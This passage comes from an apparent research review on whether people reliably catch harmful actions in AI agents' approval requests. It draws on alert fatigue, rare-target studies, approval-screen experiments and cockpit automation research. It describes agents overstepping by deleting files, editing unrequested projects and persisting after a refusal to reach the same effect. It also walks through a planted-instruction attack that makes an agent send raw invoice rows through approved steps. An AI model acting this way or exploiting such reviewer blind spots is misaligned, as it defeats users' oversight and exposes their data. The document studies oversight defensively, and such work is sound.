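Doctors receive alerts that, much like approval requests, concern a specific case. A medical records system may remind a doctor that a particular patient is due for a vaccine, or warn that a drug the doctor is prescribing interacts with another the patient takes. The patient and the recommendation change from one alert to the next, while the format stays the same.

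A clinician who accepts a reminder does what it recommends, which takes more effort than dismissing it. With an agent, approving usually takes the least effort, so a fall in clinicians' acceptance of reminders is comparable to a rise in unexamined approvals.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Many of the refusals were probably justified, because clinicians know things about their patients that the records do not contain. But alerts about a named patient do not guarantee a careful response. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that some alerts were irrelevant to their role,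 so even an alert about the right patient may not be useful to the person who reads it.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for the low acceptance, overload and what they call desensitization. Desensitization is a declining response to the same alert over time, which is close to habituation. The data favored overload. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

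The researchers also followed six reminders from the month they were introduced. If clinicians had habituated to them, acceptance would have been highest at the start and then fallen. Only one reminder, for a flu vaccine, showed that pattern, and the decline probably came from patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

This gives the hopeful argument only limited support. Clinicians did not steadily tune out a reminder that concerned a different patient each time, and they responded less to exact repeats. But the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and a new reminder came in a familiar format. If clinicians' habituation to old reminders had carried over to new ones, acceptance would have been low from the first month and had little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues accept that heavy exposure may have hidden some desensitization. They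 also cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

The lower acceptance of repeated reminders is not clear evidence of habituation either. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later copies 88 percent of the time, perhaps because their original reason still applied. Those who accepted it the first time dismissed later copies 52 percent of the time. Repeated reminders are more familiar but also less likely to contain anything new, and these data can't separate the two effects.

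Lack of time could account for much of the 30 percent drop. Clinicians typically received about three reminders per visit. A clinician with time to act on only one would accept one in three, or one in four if a fourth were added, which is a 25 percent drop even if attention did not fade. Varying the text would not help, because the clinician would still have four reminders to read instead of three. The same applies to a programmer with dozens of requests to answer before the end of the day.

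### False alarms and rare targets

False-alarm learning depends on how often a message has turned out to matter, and varied content does not change that. For example, hospital monitors that track vital signs send varied alerts, each about one patient and one measurement. Yet *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of 48 studies of such alerts, reports mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have signaled that a patient was getting worse. In some hospitals, staff switched alarms off on purpose.

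Ancker and colleagues describe probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so has proved useful. If reviewers of an agent's actions behaved this way and 0.5 percent of requests were harmful, they would closely examine only about one request in 200. This calculation applies the idea too literally, but it shows why new wording would not restore their vigilance, since it would not change how often requests are harmful.

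Specific content may help by letting people learn that some kinds of request are more dangerous than others. People who see an identical warning every time can only learn to trust or distrust all of them. A programmer may stop reading requests to run tests but still check anything that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. This would be a sensible way to use limited attention as long as harmful actions belong to kinds that look dangerous, but the programmer would miss a harmful instruction inside a test script.

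The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, is harder to avoid. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed the tool far more often when it rarely appeared, even though the images kept changing. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review later research in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and report that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent or more.

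Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets become rare, people can still tell them from their surroundings almost as well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one and may stop searching sooner. A reviewer of an agent's actions could therefore read a suspicious command, understand it, and still decide that it was probably fine. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found this effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

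Varied content may even make fading attention worse. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

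Harmful actions by agents also come in many kinds, such as deleting a database, publishing a password or loosening an access rule. If 1 request in 200 is harmful and the harmful ones are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind appears once in 2,000 requests. The variety that is supposed to keep reviewers interested also leaves them with almost no experience of any particular danger.

These findings may not apply directly to approving an agent's actions, because reading a line of text is different from searching a picture, and some misses in the laboratory are slips of the hand. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people who rarely saw a target responded too quickly, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last response. Later researchers have generally found the tendency to miss rare targets hard to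 remove. A reviewer who approves a command too quickly may also have no chance to correct the mistake, because the agent's software can run the command immediately.

The low-prevalence effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people missed targets more often when the targets were rare if they learned after each decision whether it was right, but little or no more often if they did not. People who review an agent's actions soon see that they were right to approve a harmless command, because the work continues, but they may not discover for weeks that they approved a harmful one. This feedback would teach them that harmful commands are rare but not that they miss some, so the effect probably applies to them, though no one has tested this.

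The best remaining reason to hope that varied content helps comes from *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If drifting attention is also the main cause of misses with approval requests, commands that tell people something they want to know about their own project could help them stay focused. But the testers whose catch rate fell to 5 percent after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment were presumably reading varied commands too.

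Varied text probably slows habituation among people who are still reading, but how much is unknown. Researchers would need to measure it with a planted-action test in which some people answer near-identical requests and others answer varied ones, with the same dialog, number of requests and share of harmful actions. The best available evidence is still the field experiment with apps, in which changing the text in a fixed frame did not prevent a steep decline. A designer who relies on varied commands alone to keep reviewers attentive should expect some decline, starting from whatever habits people bring from other dialogs.

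## Whether people can judge the action they are shown

Someone who reads an approval request carefully may still be unable to tell whether the action is harmful. Specific details can hold a reader's interest but leave them with a harder decision than a browser warning does.

A certificate warning requires little judgment. A user who doesn't know what a certificate is can stay safe by trusting the browser's developers and turning back. An approval request usually comes without a recommendation, so the reader has to work out what the action would do and whether they want it.

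The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists five questions to answer before approving anything the user did not write. Which files, account or host does the command touch? Does it name an exact target, or use a broad wildcard that could match many files? Can the user undo it? Could it print a password or other credential? Would a read-only command give the same information? A programmer can answer all five for `rm notes.txt` almost at once. A request to run `python3 setup.py` contains none of the answers, because the command runs whatever is in the script.

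### What the user already knows

The case for specific content rests on users knowing what they asked the agent to do, an advantage that people reading browser warnings lack. Someone who asked for help with a trip needs no technical knowledge to see that a request to post on social media is out of place.

Software practitioners report using their knowledge of the task to judge an agent's requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It*, 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 63.6 percent said they read unexpected requests more carefully. One interviewee said they would probably decline a request that seemed unrelated to the work.

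Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterward. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and 40.3 percent of the others.

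These participants did not approve everything, and they decided quickly, taking an average of 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Most refused to let the assistant read their bank transactions (35 percent approved) or announce publicly that they were traveling (21 percent). But 88 percent let it call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may welcome help beyond the task. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate for unrequested actions was 32 percent.

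Overload doesn't explain the remaining approvals very well. A second group of 44 people saw only ten requests, because a model had allowed eight of the necessary actions without asking them. Seven of the ten requests went beyond the task, and people approved 46.1 percent of those. The two groups are too small to show that fewer requests made people's judgment worse, but there is no sign that they improved it. The day was a simulation with no real money or messages, and unrequested actions were far more common than they would be with most real agents.

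People can know what task an agent is doing and still misjudge what data it needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether a simulated assistant could share items of their personal data with tools such as a travel booking service. Every question included a reminder to be careful, and a quarter of the questions included data that the tool did not need. Participants also picked out the data they thought a task required. They refused to share an unnecessary item 62.5 percent of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2 percent of the time when they wrongly believed that the tool needed it.

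Participants' decisions also depended on the kind of data. They withheld their Social Security number in about 46 percent of cases where a tool needed it, but let a tool have the name of their online workspace in 89 percent of cases, often when the tool had no use for it. Most people know that a Social Security number is sensitive, but few know what a travel or messaging tool does with a workspace name. Showing people the specific data helps most when they recognize it and can tell without research whether the tool should have it.

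### Commands without their effects

Yan's participants read descriptions of consequences, such as spending $12 on travel insurance. Coding agents mostly display commands, so a reader has to work out what a command would do before comparing it with the task.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The approval request contained a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error and stopped if it did not, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. A reader who knows shell syntax could work out in perhaps ten or twenty seconds that the script would change only one word, but other readers would have to guess. The request also offered a standing permission for the script's editing command, which would cover later edits to other files.

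Short commands can be worse, because even an expert may be unable to judge them from their text. The paper describes a programmer whose agent proposes `cargo build`, the usual way to compile a Rust program. If one of the project's downloaded libraries is malicious, its build script can read the programmer's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and change the shell's settings. As with the `make` command in *Shall We Approve?*, the request contains no sign of the danger, so the programmer would have to inspect the build scripts of every library the project uses.

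The paper's 290 reports show that this happens in practice. The researchers gathered them from February 2024 to March 2026, taking 205 from the issue trackers of software projects and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of vulnerabilities. The researchers counted 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. They worked out categories by hand on 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the labels. In 31 reports, one cause they listed was an approval request that gave the user too little information to decide.

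That is about 11 percent of the reports, well below the share that involved automatic approval. At least six reports involved both causes. The 11 percent doesn't measure how often requests are uninformative, because people post about an agent that wiped a drive, not about a command they understood and refused. People who post may also leave out that they approved the damaging command, or blame the wording of a request they never read. The researchers built a file system that lets users review an agent's changes instead of its commands, so they had some reason to find fault with reviewing commands. The 31 reports do show that approval can fail for a reason other than fatigue, because a fresh and alert reviewer would have lacked the same information.

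An error of this kind may do serious harm. In 40 percent of the incident and attack reports where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files, the loss was permanent. Most users noticed the harm at once, but by then the command had run.

### Breaches that no single request reveals

Translating commands into effects would still leave out harm that depends on what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example involving invoices:

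1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor summary totals only.
2. The agent opens the invoices. It can't add up totals without the individual rows, so a user who had to approve this step would be right to do so.
3. The agent reads a note from a supplier that contains planted instructions. Following them, it copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Nothing has left the user's computer yet, and an honest agent might well have made such a file for its own calculations.
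4. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is what anyone would expect.

The fourth step breaks the user's rule only because of the first and third. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. To recognize one, a reviewer has to remember the restriction, know where the contents of the file came from, and connect the two. A reviewer can recognize a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, from the request alone. Refusing the earlier steps would not have been a sensible policy, since a user who never lets the agent read rows or write files will never get a report.

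A suspicious user could discover the breach by opening `report.csv` and seeing the rows, but nothing in the request gives them a reason to look. A user who opened every attachment to be safe would be taking back much of the work from the agent. Among practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It*, about 32 percent said they checked the file named in a request and 25 percent said they focused on the command or title, all of which would have looked fine here.

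*SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer through its screens, defines this kind of harm formally. Let *I* be the user's instruction and *o₁* to *oₙ* the screens the agent meets on the way. Let harm(·) be true if a careful human reader would judge that the action harms the person it is for. Each test satisfies three conditions:

harm(*I*) = false

harm(*oᵢ*) = false for every *i*

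harm(*I*, *o₁*, …, *oₙ*) = true

*SEAM* spreads three facts over different pages: one about a person, one about an object, and one that connects them. In an invented example, one page lists a colleague's nut allergy, another lists almonds among a dish's ingredients, and a third shows that the order is for that colleague. Someone who saw only the final button to place the order could not know about the danger. *SEAM* tests agents, not human reviewers, but its risky step is the final confirmation in a task of 10 to 12 steps, where an approval request would normally appear.

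The invoice example fits these conditions less well, because a careful reader of the supplier's note would have noticed the planted instructions. But the user had asked an agent to read the note so they wouldn't have to. The problem can also arise without an attacker, as in the allergy case, so better protection against planted instructions would not remove it.

### Four screens for the same decisions

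Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's decisions improve when an approval screen shows more of the relevant history. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions of the screen. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, 960 in all, about an agent's work with email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Six of the 12 requests were harmful and six were harmless.

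The first version was a conventional request with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's earlier steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the decision, with the user's restriction quoted at the top and a sentence about the combined effect directly above the buttons. In the invoice case, that sentence stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sentence linked to the steps that supported it but did not label the action a violation.

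| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

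Participants approved fewer harmful requests at each step, and the catch rate rose from 45 to about 76 percent. They also refused slightly more harmless requests, but that increase was far too small to explain the change.

Adding information accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 points of improvement. Hossain and colleagues don't give an interval for this part. Treating the decisions as independent gives a range of about 10 to 35 points. Doubling the variance, to allow for each person having made six decisions, widens the range to about 5 to 40 points, which still excludes zero.

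The evidence for the last step, organizing the facts, is weaker. After adjusting for the scenario and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may have been no effect. Organizing the facts saved about five seconds per decision, but the interval for that saving only just excludes zero. The workload rating hardly changed.

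The organized screen also did not help people catch violations that took several steps, where one would most expect it to help. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the organized version. Thirty decisions are too few to settle the matter, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey harm that passes through several files. The invoice example has a related difficulty. A legitimate file of totals also comes from raw invoice rows, so a reader of the summary still has to work out whether the attachment contains the rows or only their sums.

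Even with the best of the four screens, people approved 7 of 40 harmful requests whose violation was local, and so visible in the request itself. They were shown the restriction and knew their task was to review requests, so missing information can't fully explain these approvals.

Two features of the design probably make the gain from added information look larger than it would be in practice. The first two screens did not include the user's restriction. Real users write that restriction themselves and may remember it, so the log partly gave participants information that a real user may already know. The organized screen also contained only accurate summaries, whereas a working product would have to generate them. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to do this, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, and 51 of 80 when it had an incomplete record of the agent's actions.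 A reviewer who relies on an incomplete summary may be worse off than one who knows that there is no summary.

The largest difference from ordinary use is that half the requests were harmful, which gave participants good practice at spotting violations and a strong reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. The results therefore show what people can work out from each screen when they are trying, but are a poor guide to what they would catch in ordinary use.

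### Developers who check the code but not the command

A survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who review an agent's code thoroughly are often not as thorough about its actions, so judging a request may not be mainly a matter of skill and care. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents produced, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference is not statistically significant, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

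Generated code stays in place, so a developer can compare it with the old version, run it and return to it later. But a command appears once, in the middle of a task, and its effects may never show up in the code. For example, an agent that reads a password file doesn't change the program, so even an excellent code review afterward would not reveal what it did.

One detail in the survey supports this explanation. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review: reading secrets, reading personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful. Only 6 of the 76 combinations of review habit and action they tested showed a reliable relationship. In one of those 6, developers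 who consulted documentation were more likely to approve reading secrets without close review.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. It probably exists because developers who rely heavily on agents hear more about incidents and also have more requests to get through, not because hearing about incidents makes them careless.

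These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, and Wu and colleagues discarded more than half of the 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. The finding about careful code reviewers suggests where developers spend their effort, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions they let through.

In the same survey, 59 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58 percent said the same about keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. A reviewer would need to track changes in this way to catch the invoice breach. Half of the respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

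People may not notice how much of a request they don't understand. In *Let the Agent Do It*, 73 percent of those surveyed believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of those interviewed described partial understanding or none. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they had expected.

### When detail is worth the reading time

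More detail would have helped in many of these cases, but it makes every request take longer to read, including the harmless ones. In the four-screen study, people took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the organized screen than with the short description. At the median times, someone who answers 200 requests a day would spend 54 minutes with the short description and 1 hour 51 minutes with the organized screen. Practice would reduce both figures, but few people who hand over a task to save time will spend two hours supervising it.

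The benefit, however, depends on how many requests are harmful. The table compares the organized screen with the short description over 10,000 requests, using the approval rates and median times that Hossain and colleagues measured. The organized screen adds about 47 hours of reading regardless of how many requests are harmful.

| Harmful share of requests | Additional harmful actions refused | Additional harmless actions refused | Additional reading time per harmful action refused |
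|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,542 | 292 | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 154 | 554 | 18 minutes |
| 0.5% | 15 | 580 | 3 hours |

The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that people would read the 10,000th request as carefully as the volunteers read their twelfth. Spending three hours to stop the release of a client's records is reasonable, but spending that long to stop a change the user could reverse in a minute is ridiculous.

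In practice, people would probably not spend the time needed to read the detail. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It*, 42.1 percent of practitioners said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. When every request includes a lot of detail, people skim it to get through the day, and someone who skims a long log may learn no more than someone who reads a short description.

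Specific details improve decisions when they describe an action's effect in terms the user can compare with something they already know, such as a recipient, an amount or the purpose of the task. Yan's participants took about eight seconds to make that comparison and refused most of what they had not asked for. Details add to overload when users have to work out the effect from a script, a library or a dozen earlier steps, and have to do so for every request, even when little is at stake. Full detail is therefore easiest to justify for the few actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the user's control. Even then, users need to see the history as well as the action, or a request like the one for `report.csv` will pass a careful inspection.

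## Requests that arrive in the middle of delegated work

The volunteers who compared the four approval screens had nothing to do except review requests. People often give an agent a job so they can do something else, and its requests may arrive while they are writing an email, in a meeting or supervising a second agent.

A certificate warning interrupts something the user is doing at that moment. She has just clicked a link, is looking at the window where the warning appears, and knows why she wanted the page. An agent's request may arrive half an hour after the user chose the goal, and it concerns a step she did not choose. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that delegation changes the user's main question from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

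Delegating work could make users check an agent's requests less carefully, because the requests compete with other work for their attention and because users have lost track of what the agent has been doing. It could also make users check more carefully, since they know the goal and seem to lose little by refusing.

### Answering while busy with something else

The group that tested warnings with changing appearances also studied warnings that interrupt. In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues asked 24 people in a brain scanner to accept or reject permission warnings for browser extensions. Participants first had to learn which permissions were malicious and pass a quiz on them. They then answered 18 warnings in each of three conditions, with about seven seconds per warning. In one condition, the warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory.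 In another, they picked the code out of a list before they saw the warning. In the third, they had no code to remember.

| When the warning appeared | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| While holding a code in memory | 22.9% |
| After picking out the code | 8.8% |
| With no code to remember | 7.4% |

Participants made about two and a half times as many mistakes when the warning interrupted the memory task as when it came just afterward. The difference between the last two conditions was small enough to be chance. Everyone went through all three conditions in random order, so repetition is unlikely to explain the extra mistakes during interruption. Interruption overloads people, and it can affect the first request of the day as much as the fiftieth.

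One possible reason is that the medial temporal lobe, a brain region used to recall facts, was less active in the scans when a warning interrupted the memory task. Participants whose activity fell further also tended to have a larger increase in mistakes, but a sample of 24 is too small to establish that relationship firmly. The task required them to recall which permissions were malicious. Reviewing an agent's actions also relies on memory, for example of which folder the agent should leave alone or what it read ten steps earlier.

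Participants in the scanner could not put off their answers. An approval request usually stays open, so a user can finish a sentence first, and the experiment suggests that doing so would prevent most of the additional mistakes. But the agent is idle until the user answers, so the user loses time that delegation was supposed to save. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* said that approving each step defeats the purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

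Jenkins and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 856 people. Participants watched a 30-second video, summarized it, and copied a code to another page to collect their pay. At one of nine moments, each person saw a real Chrome message offering to remove unwanted software, and the researchers recorded whether they ignored it.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
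| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page opened | 44.8% |
| On moving to a different website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing the summary | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying the code | 87.2% |

People could carry on with their task without answering the Chrome message, but an agent normally stops until it gets an answer, so users are unlikely to ignore approval requests at these rates. The order of the moments is more informative than the rates themselves. People responded most often when they were waiting and had nothing else to do. A programmer watching an agent work is in the same position, while one who has gone back to writing something else is more like the participants who were typing.

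How much an interruption weakens scrutiny depends on what people do while the agent works. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It*, 40.2 percent said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Both groups are large, so a test in which everyone watches the agent would miss part of the problem.

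Wu and colleagues found that developers who thought it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were slightly more likely to say they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was about the same for developers who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. The developers were asked about approving code, not commands, and those who find supervision hard may have harder projects.

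### Losing track of the work

Someone who returns to an agent after half an hour may be asked to approve step 40 of a job they last checked at step 3. They can read the command, but they may not know what it is for or what the agent has already changed. Users don't need this context to respond to a certificate warning, because the right response is the same whatever they did before.

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for decades, because airline pilots delegate most of their flying. They enter a route, altitude and speed, then supervise the autopilot and flight computer that carry out the instructions. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviews the errors that result. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look only at the instruments that would confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, so they can miss anything else the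 automation does.

For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits the pilot had entered for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway would often mean landing from the opposite direction, which would require new limits. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic controllers still expect the pilot to respect the old limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

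A long delay between an instruction and its effect makes errors harder to spot, because the person who gave the instruction forgets the details. On long flights, relief pilots may also have to supervise the results of instructions that someone else entered. A person who runs several agents is in a similar position, even though they wrote all the instructions themselves. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* said it was impossible to perceive what an agent's sub-agents (further agents it starts to do parts of the job) were doing.

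Olson describes a 1999 simulator study that shows how losing track of a situation can affect a decision. Some pilots used a system that loaded instructions from air traffic control directly into the flight computer. They were less aware of the aircraft's current state, and less likely to notice when an instruction to descend gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Knowing the current altitude would have made the error obvious, but the automation meant pilots no longer needed to keep track of it.

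Delegation may improve some kinds of awareness. Olson also cites research suggesting that pilots who don't have to control each detail may have a better picture of the whole route and its hazards. If the same is true of people who use agents, they should be better at noticing that the work is heading in the wrong direction than at noticing a dangerous detail. Developers' reasons for interrupting agents fit this prediction, and so does the fact that they reject plans much more often than commands, but both could have other explanations.

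Losing track of the agent's work differs from fatigue, in which a person's response weakens with repetition. Sending fewer requests could make users lose track more, because each request shows them some of what the agent is doing. Someone who answers three requests in an afternoon instead of sixty will be less tired of them but may understand each one less well.

### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" when automation proposes an action and must wait for a person to agree before carrying it out. An AI agent's approval request works the same way.

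In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well this approach works. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals. In others, the clearance was sound but the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly.

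The pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially when short of time. They did particularly badly when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

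Neither explanation involves habituation. Every descent contained a conflict, and conflicts are much rarer in ordinary flying, so the low-prevalence effect is also unlikely to explain much. The pilots may still have brought expectations from years of flying with automation that worked properly.

Another familiar problem is an agent that does more than the user expected. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's README, the file that introduces the software to its users. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The approval request for such an action can include the change the user expects, so a user who checks only for that change will miss the rest.

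Time pressure makes this kind of checking shallower. Olson summarizes research finding that people who decide in a hurry use less of the available information, give more weight to the few sources they consider important, and stay with one strategy. In the 1999 simulator study, pilots under time pressure were also significantly worse at detecting faults in how the automation carried out clearances. That study closely resembles Olson and Sarter's, so the two may not be independent evidence.

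A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, is an extreme example of the effect of haste. The crew had accepted an unexpected change of approach and had little time to prepare for it. They needed to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo but entered only the letter "R," which the flight computer matched to a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to realize it. They had not been asked to approve a proposal, so the case concerns supervision in general, but it shows that a person with too much else to do can miss even a very large error by automation.

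Approval requests resemble management by consent in the cockpit more than they resemble browser warnings, at least for the kinds of action that people will miss. A pilot or a programmer using an agent sets a goal, the software proposes a way to reach it, and agreeing is normally correct. The person has to compare the details of the proposal with their own intention, which a browser user who sees a certificate warning doesn't have to do.

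Some important differences suggest that ordinary users would do worse than the pilots. Pilots have years of training, and a flight computer follows fixed rules that they can learn, whereas an agent may do the same job differently each time. Other differences favor the agent's user. Pilots face a deadline during descent, but most approval requests can wait an hour without harm. Users can also ask the agent about its proposal, although the agent may not explain itself accurately.

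The pilots made far fewer decisions in eight descents than a person makes in a day with a coding agent, so their experience is a poor guide to how scrutiny changes over time. The field experiment with apps and Anthropic's test with planted commands are better evidence about the effect of repetition.

### Knowing the goal

Pilots missed conflicts despite knowing where they were going, so knowing the goal is not enough on its own. Users of agents still rely on it. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Practitioners judged requests by whether they fitted the task, how much damage the action could do, and where the agent was running.

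In the survey, 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Most were more willing to approve an action if the agent was working in an isolated environment (82.2 percent) or if the request was clearly limited in scope (81.3 percent). These are sensible criteria, and people who actually follow them will read the most dangerous requests most carefully.

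Time pressure can lead people to approve an agent's requests without reading them. One interviewee described working toward a deadline three hours away and said, "I'm not going to read anything." The interviewee would ask the agent to generate the code, test it afterward and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Testing catches code that doesn't work, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had uploaded a password while writing it.

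Trust has a similar effect. In the survey, 57.0 percent said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8 percent watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Of those surveyed, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people are reluctant to admit this.

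A user can reasonably trust an agent more after seeing it do good work, but a short record is weak evidence about rare harm. If an agent took a harmful action in one of every seven jobs on average, it would still complete 20 jobs without one about 5 percent of the time, because (6/7)²⁰ is roughly 0.05. A user who has seen 20 harmless jobs can therefore rule out a rate much higher than one in seven, but not one in 20 or one in 100. Even this assumes that the user would have noticed any harm, and many harmful actions leave no visible trace.

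The survey's limitations make people seem more careful than they are. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media and had them choose from prepared answers. Seventy percent said they paid close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The answers are better evidence of which reasons people consider relevant than of how often people act on them.

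### What a refusal achieves

People lose much less by refusing an agent's command than by heeding a certificate warning. The agent can usually look for another way to do the job, whereas heeding the warning means giving up the page. This should make people more willing to refuse when in doubt.

An agent that looks for another way after a refusal is helpful when the only problem is the particular command. If an agent proposes to reinstall every library in a project to fix one of them, the user can refuse and expect something less drastic. But when the problem is the command's effect, the agent's persistence works against the user. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords doesn't want it to find another way to read the file.

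Suppose that a user refuses a harmful request with probability *h*, and that after each refusal the agent proposes another action with the same harmful effect, up to *k* proposals in all. The user prevents the harm only by refusing every proposal, so if the decisions are independent:

probability of preventing the harm = *hᵏ*

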